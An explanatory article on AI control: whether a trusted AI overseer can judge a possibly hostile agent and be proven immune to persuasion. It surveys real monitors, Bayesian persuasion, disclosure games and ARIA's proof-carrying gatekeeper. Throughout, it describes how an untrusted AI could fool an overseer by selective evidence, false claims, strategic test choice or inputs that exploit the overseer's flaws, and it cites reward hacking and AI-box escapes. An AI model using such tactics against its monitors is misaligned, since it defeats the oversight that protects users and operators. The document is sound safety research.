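# Using a trusted AI to supervise a hostile AI, and whether any overseer can be proven immune to persuasion

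## The proposal and its background

Developers now run many AI systems as agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own by writing code, running commands and browsing the web. No developer can yet guarantee that an agent will behave as intended. One safeguard is to have a second AI, the overseer, judge what the agent writes and does before any of it takes effect. People need some reason to trust the overseer. The agent is the untrusted AI. As a precaution, its operators assume that it may be hostile and may be more capable than the overseer.

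The overseer has to read the untrusted AI's work to judge it, so a hostile AI could use that work to try to argue, mislead or trick the overseer into approving something harmful. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build an overseer and prove that such attempts will fail, and about whether that proof is needed.

Developers already use AI overseers without knowing whether any can be proven immune to persuasion. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, report that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that harmful actions can be blocked in time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls this a core approach to oversight.

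### What the overseer sees and does

Suppose a company that handles invoices uses an untrusted AI to maintain its software. The AI submits a change of 6,000 lines across eighty files, with a note arguing that the change makes billing faster, alters nothing else and passes every test. That may all be true, or a few of the lines may also send customers' bank details to an outside server. The overseer has to decide whether to accept the change.

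The overseer's designers choose what it reads. It needs the change itself, and they can add the covering note, the test results, the company's original request and the reasoning text that the untrusted AI wrote while planning. Extra material gives the overseer more evidence for catching an attack, but it also gives the untrusted AI more opportunity to persuade it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose reviewing model sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer loses some context as a result. If the agent sets out to delete a particular job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked that job up or invented it. The agent also still picks the commands, so it keeps some ability to influence the reviewer. Withholding the AI's prose would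 cause more difficulty for the invoice company, because 6,000 lines with no explanation are hard for any reader to follow.

After reading the material, the overseer can approve the change, block it, attach a warning or refer it to a person. Engineers call a component a guardrail if it blocks whenever its risk estimate passes a set threshold. Systems in use combine these responses. In Claude Code, a blocked agent looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns the decision to the user. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes more layers of oversight for the company's internal agents, with a model-based reviewer near the bottom, an investigative agent above it and human responders at the top.

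### Why people want an AI in the role

A person could do all this, but people who approve actions all day stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. To measure how much they were missing, the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and swapped one ordinary request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The comparison somewhat favors the AI reviewer, because the testers were working in a test environment with no project of their own at risk and Anthropic was measuring its own product. The reviewer was also being compared with inattentive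 people, and it still let 116 of the 1,053 commands through.

Volume is a separate problem that no amount of attention would fix. After a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the evaluation group METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR used AI to do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and then had to ask how far it could trust the AI's reports.

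Humans also cannot check some work no matter how much time they have. Tallinn and Ngo point out in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that expert chess and Go players already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves, even though those games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Research is harder to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that if AI agents take over AI safety research, they could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive anyone.

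Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable, but they do not conclude that the human should step back. They blame the way developers build agents and the loss of skill that comes from long use of automation, and they want tools and working practices that keep people able to judge. This is a real alternative when decisions are few and can be made slowly, but it helps less with an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

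### What "trusted" can rest on

There are several possible reasons to trust an overseer. A small model may be too weak to plan and sustain a deception. The developer may know what data and methods produced the model. Testing shows how the overseer behaved, but only in the cases someone thought to try. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof that the overseer has some stated property. Such a proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property, and "approves nothing harmful" is not yet precise enough.

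Many overseers in use have less claim to be trusted than this list suggests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to watch another as typical, and such an overseer can't be trusted on the grounds that its abilities are limited. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. They list "the monitors are trusted" as a claim for outside evaluators to test, separate from the claim that the monitors can detect misbehaviour. If the overseer and the agent are copies of one model, they may share the same flaws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, connects this problem with Juvenal's question of who guards the guards, and would allow rules requiring the two to run on different models to reduce the risk of collusion.

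An overseer must be competent as well as loyal. A loyal overseer can still approve the theft of the bank details because it does not understand the code. The two requirements are also hard to meet together. The strongest reason to think a model is not plotting is that it is unable to, and a model that is unable to plot a subtle theft may also be unable to recognise one.

Researchers call the distance between the two AIs the capability gap, and often measure it in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who wants to get past it. If the opponent's rating at that game is d points higher, the guard's chance of winning is

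p = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equally rated players each win half their games, while a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9%. But these ratings measure skill at a particular game, and general ability does not improve that skill equally for both sides. In some of the games Engels and colleagues ran, more general ability helped the guard but barely helped the opponent, while in a game about hidden flaws in code, it helped the opponent more. A weak overseer is therefore not hopeless in every setting, but code review may be one of the less favourable ones.

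One suggested way around the dilemma is to have a trusted model vet a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and vets the next. The capability gap stays small at each step, but every step has to work. If five steps each have a 95% chance of working, and failures are independent, the chance that all five work is about 77%.

### Three ways to move a verdict

Persuasion here means changing a judge's verdict through what one shows or tells it, whether for good or bad reasons. An honest note explaining a confusing function to the overseer is legitimate persuasion. Manipulation is persuasion that misrepresents the facts or exploits flaws in the judge's reasoning. The untrusted AI can try to get its change approved in three quite different ways.

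The hostile AI can show true evidence selectively. Every sentence in the note is accurate and every test it lists passes, but the note leaves out the one part of the system that the tests don't cover. Tallinn and Ngo give an example from an early experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The image was accurate, but the person had no second camera to show that the claw wasn't holding the ball.

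The untrusted AI can make false claims. For example, it might write that a new module only keeps local records when the module also sends data out. A false claim at least gives the overseer something definite to check, but checking it may require examining every file the module touches.

The hostile AI can also exploit a flaw in the overseer's network. An AI overseer is a neural network, a large mathematical function that its developers fitted to examples, and it may give unfamiliar input a high score for no good reason. The change might contain text that makes the overseer more likely to approve it, even though a human reader would find no argument in that text. Tallinn and Ngo describe a mild version, in which researchers trained agents against a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings. Once people stopped supplying fresh ratings, the agents found undesirable behaviour that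 the reward model still scored highly.

The three routes need different remedies. A rival that points out omissions helps against selective truth but does little against an input that exploits flaws in the judge's network. A judge without those flaws could still be persuaded by a one-sided case. None of the routes requires the AI to be malicious. Tallinn and Ngo, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explain that an AI in training learns to act on its surroundings in whatever way raises its score, and those surroundings include the people who give the score.

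### From boxed AIs to automated supervisors

The worry that an AI could persuade its overseers predates current AI systems. Around 2002, a common proposal for a dangerous AI was to seal it in a computer with a single text channel to its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its way out, and offered to demonstrate this to people who thought it impossible. Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper in a private chat lasting at least two hours. The gatekeeper needed no reason to refuse, and would receive $10 in the first game (March 2002) or $20 in the second (July 2002) if the AI stayed in. Both gatekeepers let it out. Yudkowsky then played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

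The players agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list that July that readers of a transcript would decide they would not have been convinced. He may be right, but without transcripts nobody else can examine what happened. The same person played the AI in all five games, and Yudkowsky describes the results on his own page as "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are evidence against the claim that a person who has resolved to say no will always say no, but they don't provide a failure rate or any information about a software overseer. The gatekeeper's task was also easier than the overseer's in one respect, because a gatekeeper can win the game by refusing everything, whereas an overseer that refuses every change leaves the invoice company with an AI it cannot use.

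Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined AI confinement more systematically in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They considered an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and reviewed methods for controlling it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. People would build an oracle for its answers, so someone would have to read them and decide what to do.

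In these writings, the overseer who reads the AI's messages is usually human. About a decade later, Tallinn and Ngo considered what happens when people delegate the supervision to AI as well. They distinguished tools that extend what a human can supervise, such as reward models, from "recursive supervision", in which an AI acting on people's behalf supervises another AI and may itself be supervised by a third. Their leading example was debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. They considered all such schemes speculative at the time.

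### The terms of the dispute

Research on these schemes is called scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker judge, human or machine, accurately supervise a stronger AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others.

The terms soundness and completeness come from the mathematics of proof, where a prover argues for a claim and a weaker verifier checks the argument. In the running example, the untrusted AI is the prover, the overseer is the verifier, and the claim is that the change speeds up billing and does nothing else. Soundness limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover argues for it honestly. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because an overseer that blocks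 everything is perfectly sound and one that approves everything is perfectly complete.

A soundness guarantee holds whatever the prover does, so it would cover every command and every argument that any prover could come up with, including those no tester has imagined. Anthropic's 89%, by contrast, describes how a reviewer did on one collection of commands. Even with a soundness guarantee, the permitted error rate matters. If a false claim has a 1% chance of getting through and a hostile AI can make a hundred independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, which is a good reason to call in a person after a few refusals.

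There are four main views on how far an overseer can be proven safe. Some researchers think a proof is possible if designers build the overseer for that purpose from the start. Others accept that the overseer will be fallible and look for rules of exchange, such as debate, under which it still tends to reach the truth. Sceptics hold that no proof of immunity is possible for an overseer that has to judge open-ended work. Many people who run such systems today think a fallible overseer is enough if they measure how often it fails and keep other safeguards as backup. The research agenda in AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for both formal guarantees and impossibility results.

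## What immunity to persuasion could mean

An overseer that ignored everything the untrusted AI told it could never be persuaded, but it would be of little use to the invoice company, whose AI sometimes has a good explanation for strange-looking code. An overseer that can learn from good explanations can also be persuaded by bad ones, unless it can always tell them apart. A useful definition of immunity therefore has to require that an overseer resist bad explanations, without counting a refusal to listen as success.

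Courts face the same problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) considers language models as possible legal decision-makers and concludes that a judge must be "persuadable, but not unduly so". A good judge sometimes changes position after a compelling argument but doesn't simply agree with whoever spoke last.

In language models, resistance to bad arguments often comes with resistance to good ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that models under pressure to change their answers accepted 93% of valid corrections and 79% of misinformation on knowledge questions. On safety questions, they accepted much less of both, 54% of valid corrections and 52% of misinformation, and the gap between the two shrank from 14 percentage points to 2.

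Resisting persuasion can also be dangerous. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents chose among four rooms, one of them deadly, and only one agent knew which. When the informed agent gave an honest warning, listeners that challenged it entered the deadly room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. The experimenters didn't assign scepticism at random, so it may not explain the whole difference. The warnings also came without evidence, so listeners had little basis for judging them except their opinion of the speaker.

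Immunity to persuasion could plausibly be defined in three ways. It could mean that the overseer's verdict does not depend on the untrusted AI's words (invariance), that the overseer rarely accepts false claims (soundness), or that the overseer reasons correctly from whatever it receives (Bayesian updating).

### Invariance: a verdict that ignores the AI's words

Write V(x, m) for the overseer's verdict on evidence x accompanied by message m. The overseer is invariant if

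V(x, m) = V(x, m′) for every x and every pair of messages m and m′.

The name comes from rational choice theory, which requires a person to make the same choice when someone describes the same problem differently. People often choose differently, which psychologists call a framing effect.

Engineers can prove invariance fairly easily for some systems. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) study models that read a case and return only a probability, an option or a score. The input is a record of the case followed by entries from authorized sources, such as a designated reviewer, and from outsiders. The researchers found that outsiders' comments can turn correct decisions into wrong ones without adding any facts. Their defence, the Provenance Gate, compares the model's decision on the full input with its decision when the outsiders' entries are removed. If the two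 differ, the gate returns the decision made without those entries.

Outsiders provably cannot affect the result, because the returned decision comes from a run in which the model never saw their text. This holds however persuasive the text is and whatever flaws the model has. The guarantee requires that the application know who wrote each entry and that outsiders be unable to change the record, the question or the labels.

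This immunity also blocks valid corrections. If the model misreads the record and a customer points out the mistake, the gate holds back the correction along with everything else that outsiders cause. The proof shows that the decision is independent of outsiders, not that it is right, so the model's own errors remain.

Code review raises a more basic difficulty because the evidence and the message are the same text. A support ticket has a record that outsiders can't alter, but the untrusted AI wrote all 6,000 lines of the change that the invoice company's overseer has to judge. The company can remove the covering note, much as Claude Code withholds the agent's prose from its reviewer, but an overseer whose verdict didn't depend on the code would be pointless. The company could ask for a narrower, sensible property, that any two versions of the change that do the same thing get the same verdict,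 whatever comments and variable names the AI chose. But stating this precisely requires a definition of "the same thing", and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike.

Researchers can still test for invariance in limited ways. *Jagged Judges* (2026) describes asking an AI judge the same question ten times, adding a random string of 64 characters to its instructions, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. None of these steps gives the judge new information, so any change of verdict is a failure. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that even a hedged comment with no authority behind it reversed about 10% of AI judges' correct verdicts. Passing tests like these would not prove that a judge is invariant.

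### Soundness: a limit on false claims

Soundness allows the untrusted AI's words to influence the overseer, as long as they rarely lead it to accept something false. An overseer V is sound with error δ if, for every false claim x and every strategy P* that a prover might use,

Pr[V accepts x after dealing with P*] ≤ δ.

An overseer that blocks everything meets this condition with δ = 0, so a designer has to require completeness as well.

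The probability here comes from the overseer's own random choices, not from an assumption about how often the untrusted AI misbehaves. Suppose the claim is that none of the eighty files in the change sends data to an outside server. The overseer opens twenty of them at random and always recognises such code when it sees it. If one file contains such code, the overseer finds it with probability 20/80, or 25%, so δ is 75%. Knowing the full procedure doesn't help the AI, because it can't predict which files the overseer will open. To reduce δ to 5%, the overseer has to open 76 files.

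The overseer gains little this way, because it does nearly all the work itself. For some kinds of claim, computer scientists have found protocols in which a prover's help greatly reduces the computation needed for checking, and the soundness bound still holds.

The main limitation of soundness is that it applies only to claims that are definitely true or false. "This change sends no customer data to an outside server" is close to being such a claim, but "This change is good for the company" isn't. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose cases of the second kind, fifteen appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, because competent experts disagreed about the answer. Nobody can state a soundness bound for those cases, because nobody can say which verdicts are false. They instead measured how much an AI judge's decision varied with the quality of the advocate on each side. This is useful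 where no answer key exists, but it doesn't show whether the judge was swayed by the better advocate's style or by a better argument.

### Correct updating, and why it is not immunity

Perhaps an overseer only has to reason well to be immune to persuasion. A Bayesian judge begins with a prior, the probability it gives a claim before seeing any evidence. It revises that probability by Bayes's rule as evidence arrives, then chooses the action with the best expected result. Flattery and repetition do not affect such a judge unless they carry information, and it takes the speaker's motives into account.

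*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a self-interested party can still steer this judge. In its example, 30% of defendants in a criminal court are guilty. The judge wants to reach the just verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the result fully and honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

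If the prosecutor does not investigate at all, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can do better than either by choosing an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and also a share q of the innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is

P(guilty | flagged) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

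The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7q to be no more than 0.3. The largest share of innocent people that the prosecutor can flag is therefore q = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation flags all 30 who are guilty and 3/7 of the 70 who are innocent, which is another 30. The judge convicts all 60 while knowing that half of them are innocent. (At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that the judge then convicts. If the prosecutor flagged very slightly fewer innocent people, the judge would have a positive reason to.)

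The judge has made no mistake in reasoning. Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's later beliefs average out to the prior, and they do. In 60% of cases the judge assigns guilt a probability of 0.5, and in the other 40% a probability of 0, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because the judge's action changes abruptly at a threshold. Evidence that makes the judge more confident of innocence doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge was going to acquit anyway, while evidence that raises the judge's belief in guilt just enough to reach the threshold leads to a conviction.

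Correct updating does protect the judge in one respect, because listening to the prosecutor does no harm on average, by the judge's own measure. Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, which is again 70. The judge gains nothing from the information because the prosecutor captures all of its benefit.

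The result looks much worse when judged by soundness. If the claim is "this defendant is guilty," completeness is perfect because the judge convicts every guilty defendant. But the judge also convicts 3/7 of innocent defendants, so the soundness error is about 43%, which is too high for a security system even though the judge is entirely rational.

How much a stricter threshold helps depends on the prior. If the prior probability of guilt is p and the judge convicts only when that probability reaches t or higher, with t above p, then by the same derivation the prosecutor gets convictions in a fraction p/t of cases. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.99, that is 30.3%, barely more than the 30% an honest investigation would produce. For an overseer of software, the prior usually favors approval, because most changes are harmless. Suppose 980 changes in every 1,000 are harmless and the overseer approves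 only when it is 99% sure. An untrusted AI that controls which tests get run could, in principle, choose tests that all the harmless changes and about half of the harmful ones pass. The overseer would then approve about 10 of the 20 harmful changes and still meet its standard, because 99% of its approvals would be safe.

The example also depends on the overseer knowing that 2% of changes are harmful. If the AI turns hostile without the overseer knowing, this prior and everything the overseer calculates from it will be wrong. Soundness does not involve a prior, which is a good reason to prefer it when the AI may be hostile.

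A hostile AI may lack the prosecutor's power to commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor settles on the investigation in advance and can't distort or conceal the result. They prove that no other form of communication would let the prosecutor gain more from the same judge, so p/t is also an upper limit on the share. Lying does not raise it, because a Bayesian judge who understands the liar's incentives discounts the lies.

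Applying that ceiling to a real overseer is harder. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* applies the model to persuasive AI, and the discussion there includes the objection that in most cases nobody could practically define the possible states of the world. A court case has two states, guilty and innocent. To update correctly on a code change, the overseer would need a probability for everything the code might do, and a large neural network doesn't come with such a list.

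### Treating silence as bad news

The prosecutor succeeded partly by leaving the truth unknown. A party that already knows the facts is in a weaker position, because the judge can ask why it has not disclosed them. Economists study this situation in disclosure games, where the informed party can withhold evidence but not falsify it.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can report a fact exactly, report it vaguely or leave it out, but can't state anything false. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own), the salesman makes only empty reports and the buyer ignores every report, as the useless overseer does. Milgrom considers this outcome unnatural, since a buyer would hardly ignore precise and relevant information, and so requires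 the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, including unexpected ones.

With this requirement, the salesman hides nothing that matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the usual explanation, which economists call unravelling. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by revealing it. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3 and would assume 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal theirs. That would leave only 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also speak up. Only the worst sellers have no reason to disclose, and buyers correctly assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

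Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always report everything, so any report the salesman prefers must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the truth. But a rational buyer's estimates must equal the truth on average. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can't ever be too high, so the salesman has concealed nothing relevant.

An overseer should therefore be designed to treat anything that the untrusted AI could have shown, but did not, as evidence against that AI. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a strategically sophisticated judge may not need competing parties to get at the facts, provided that the judge is well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want. If the judge lacks this knowledge, competition is not enough in general, but it can be when the parties' interests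 are sufficiently opposed.

Each of these conditions can fail when an AI oversees another AI.

Evidence must be verifiable, and checking it takes money and time. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game in which one language model mixes checkable and uncheckable claims and another has a limited budget for checking them. They note that when checking takes a lot of money or time, or the evidence may simply be missing, silence becomes ambiguous and full disclosure can no longer be expected. In tournaments about insurance claims, job applications and used cars, models that were good at presenting a case were often poor at judging one, and vice versa. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that argues well will also interpret omissions well.

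The overseer must also know what information the AI has. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An untrusted AI that has left out a failed test can claim that it never ran the test, and it may avoid running tests whose results it would have to share. Missing evidence is a bad sign only if an honest AI could have provided it. An honest AI can show a test result, but it may have no document to show that its 6,000 lines contain no hidden theft. An overseer that assumes the worst whenever anything is absent will therefore block honest changes too.

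Milgrom also analyses the problem of limited attention. If the buyer can take in only k of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported, but never learns what the unreported facts are. An overseer that can read only part of a codebase is in the same position if the untrusted AI chooses which part.

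People don't reason this way even in simple cases. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had volunteers play the game with numbers from 1 to 5 for 45 rounds, switching between the two roles. In theory, receivers should guess 1 when the sender stays silent. Most receivers consistently guessed higher, and senders took advantage by withholding numbers that, in theory, they should have revealed. Practice alone didn't fix the mistake. Receivers improved when the experimenters told them the true number after each round, or told them how often senders with each number had stayed silent. Developers could give an AI overseer similar feedback in training, where they know the right answers, but this would improve its habits without proving it immune to persuasion.

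### Can a specification separate persuasion from manipulation?

People who want an overseer immune to persuasion usually mean that it should resist manipulation but remain open to good reasons. Proving this would require a mathematically precise distinction between manipulation and good reasons, and there are several ways to attempt one.

Wang and colleagues define a change of decision as legitimate if and only if it can be traced to a change in the facts from an authorized source, and they count any other change as manipulation. A program can apply this rule because it needs only the labels on the entries. But the rule departs from the ordinary meaning of "manipulation", since the customer who corrects the model's misreading counts as a manipulator, while an authorized reviewer who submits a false fact does not.

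Another approach is to judge messages by their content and call a message manipulative if it misrepresents the facts. This definition is closer to ordinary usage, but to apply it the overseer would already have to know the facts, in which case it would not need the message.

A definition could also compare the overseer with an ideal reasoner, so that manipulation is any influence that works on the overseer but would not work on a Bayesian with the same information. Kamenica (2019), a survey of the field, defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information to a rational decision-maker, so manipulation would be whatever influence is left over. This definition of manipulation is exact if someone can supply the ideal reasoner's prior and list of possible states, so the objection from the discussion of Tadepalli's post applies again.

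Even a perfect line between persuasion and manipulation would not give the invoice company what it needs, as the prosecutor example shows. The prosecutor did not manipulate the judge, since every report was true and the judge reasoned correctly, yet 30 innocent people in every 100 defendants still went to prison. A proof that no one can manipulate the overseer would not prevent this kind of error. Soundness would limit it, because soundness limits how often a false claim succeeds by any means, honest or not. Soundness is therefore the better target when a designer can state the claim precisely. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters most for judgments that no one can reduce to a definite claim, where a specification is also hardest to write.

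### What a proof would need

Under any of these definitions, a proof of immunity needs a specification of the property, a model of the overseer, a set of allowed inputs, and a checkable argument that covers every input in that set.

The Provenance Gate has all four in simple form. Its specification is that the returned decision doesn't depend on outsiders' entries. The model of the overseer is simple because the proof treats the neural network as a sealed box and considers only its inputs. The allowed inputs are all texts that outsiders could write, as long as the labels stay correct. The argument takes a few lines. This simplicity is possible because the property concerns the flow of information, not the quality of the judgment.

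The invoice company wants a stronger property, which makes each part harder. Its specification might be that the overseer has at most a 1% chance of approving a change that sends customer data to an unlisted server. An overseer could meet this specification and still approve a change that deletes the data. An error in the specification does lasting damage because a valid proof of the wrong property looks just like success.

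The proof's model of the overseer has to match the system that the company runs. For an AI, this includes the numbers inside the network, the rounding when the computer multiplies them, and the software that assembles the input and acts on the verdict. If the company updates the network, it needs a new proof or an argument that the old one still applies.

A proof of immunity must cover every input that a hostile AI could submit. Testing can't cover them all, because a model that distinguishes 100,000 tokens can receive 10^5000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens, and a 6,000-line change is far longer than that. The proof therefore has to cover whole classes of inputs at once by reasoning about the overseer's structure, and researchers disagree about whether a large trained network has enough usable structure. A designer can make the proof easier by restricting the inputs, for instance to a fixed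 form with no free text, but then something outside the proof has to enforce the restriction.

Finally, a person or a simple program must be able to check the proof step by step. Otherwise the company would have to trust whoever wrote it, and the proof was supposed to replace that kind of trust. If the checking is reliable, even the untrusted AI could write the proof.

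## Overseers designed to come with a proof of safety

Researchers who hope to prove an overseer safe would design it to make that proof possible. In one design, a simple program allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. In another, developers train a neural network to predict harm, using a method that never rewards it for the effects of its predictions.

### The gatekeeper

In 2024, a group including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

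ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set out to build an overseer that comes with a proof of safety. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. ARIA wanted safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

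Suppose an untrusted AI manages an island's backup power battery. The battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, and the AI proposes to sell 30. The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance that the battery will fall below 20 megawatt-hours in the next four hours. According to the world model, the chance that the island draws more than 10 megawatt-hours in any one hour is at most 0.02%.

The AI has to attach a proof to its proposal. If the island uses at most 10 megawatt-hours each hour, it uses at most 40 over the four hours, which leaves 100 − 30 − 40 = 30 megawatt-hours. The chance that it uses more than 10 in any of the four hours is at most 4 × 0.02% = 0.08%, which is within the limit. The checker confirms each step and the sale goes ahead. If the AI asks to sell 45 megawatt-hours instead, the same calculation leaves only 15. The AI can't complete the proof, so the gatekeeper refuses the sale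 and a simpler backup controller takes over.

The AI might add that the evening will be mild and demand will be low, but the gatekeeper uses a forecast only if it is already part of the world model. The Provenance Gate was also immune to outsiders' comments, but it offered no assurance that its decisions were right. By contrast, every action the gatekeeper approves meets the specification, as long as the world model is accurate. However, the gatekeeper can also reject safe actions, and selling 45 megawatt-hours might have been safe on a mild evening.

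The invoice company could require the same thing of its code. A gatekeeper accepts only code that the untrusted AI has written in a way that allows a proof, so it doesn't have to decide what an arbitrary program does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple contrasts code that passes tests with code that carries a proof checked by a small trusted program. The proof is much harder for an AI to fake, because it has to cover every case, not just the ones tested.

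Engineers have already built systems with proofs of safety on a small scale. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan for ARIA's programme, cites HACMS, an American military research project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs grew too fast for engineers to do the same with large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. AI could also search for certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind, a Lyapunov function, proves that a system will settle down by assigning each of its states a number that keeps falling as the system runs. An operator could use one to show that a controller keeps a power grid stable.

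### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and divided it into three parts. In the first, one team would build the language and software for writing world models and checking proofs. In the second, others would use frontier AI to help experts write the models and to train the agents. The third would put a gatekeeper in charge of an agent in a real industry. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to have a scalable proof of concept in one field by the end of the programme. ARIA hoped such results would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

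In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA announced that it had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the skills ARIA had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools for modelling and proof.

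ARIA later dropped its planned call for further projects in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a reason: the plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this false. A gatekeeper protects only against an AI whose operator chooses to use one, and anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper.

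Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by helping people build secure software. ARIA says it believes in the original vision as much as before, and it doesn't report that any gatekeeper failed a trial. Its change of plan is therefore evidence that gatekeepers may come too late or that too few people will use them, but it is little evidence about whether they would work.

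Ammann also points to a weakness that would remain even if everyone used gatekeepers. As AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The island's specification mentions only the battery, so selling 30 megawatt-hours at once would still have a valid proof even if it overloaded a cable and blacked out the island. The figure of 0.02% might come from summer records and be wrong in winter. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model, and tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

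The untrusted AI can no longer argue with the gatekeeper, but an AI may still influence the people who write the specification. ARIA wants people and AI systems to develop world models and specifications together, and its plan lists as an open question how much help people can get from AI whose alignment and reliability are uncertain. No proof covers the judgment of the people writing the specification, but they have advantages over an overseer of individual actions, since they can take weeks over a document and show it to outside experts.

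### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of the world, and nobody has one for much of what AI agents do. Bengio, a computer scientist who co-leads the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, wants an overseer that learns its model from data. His team proposed this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for its safety.

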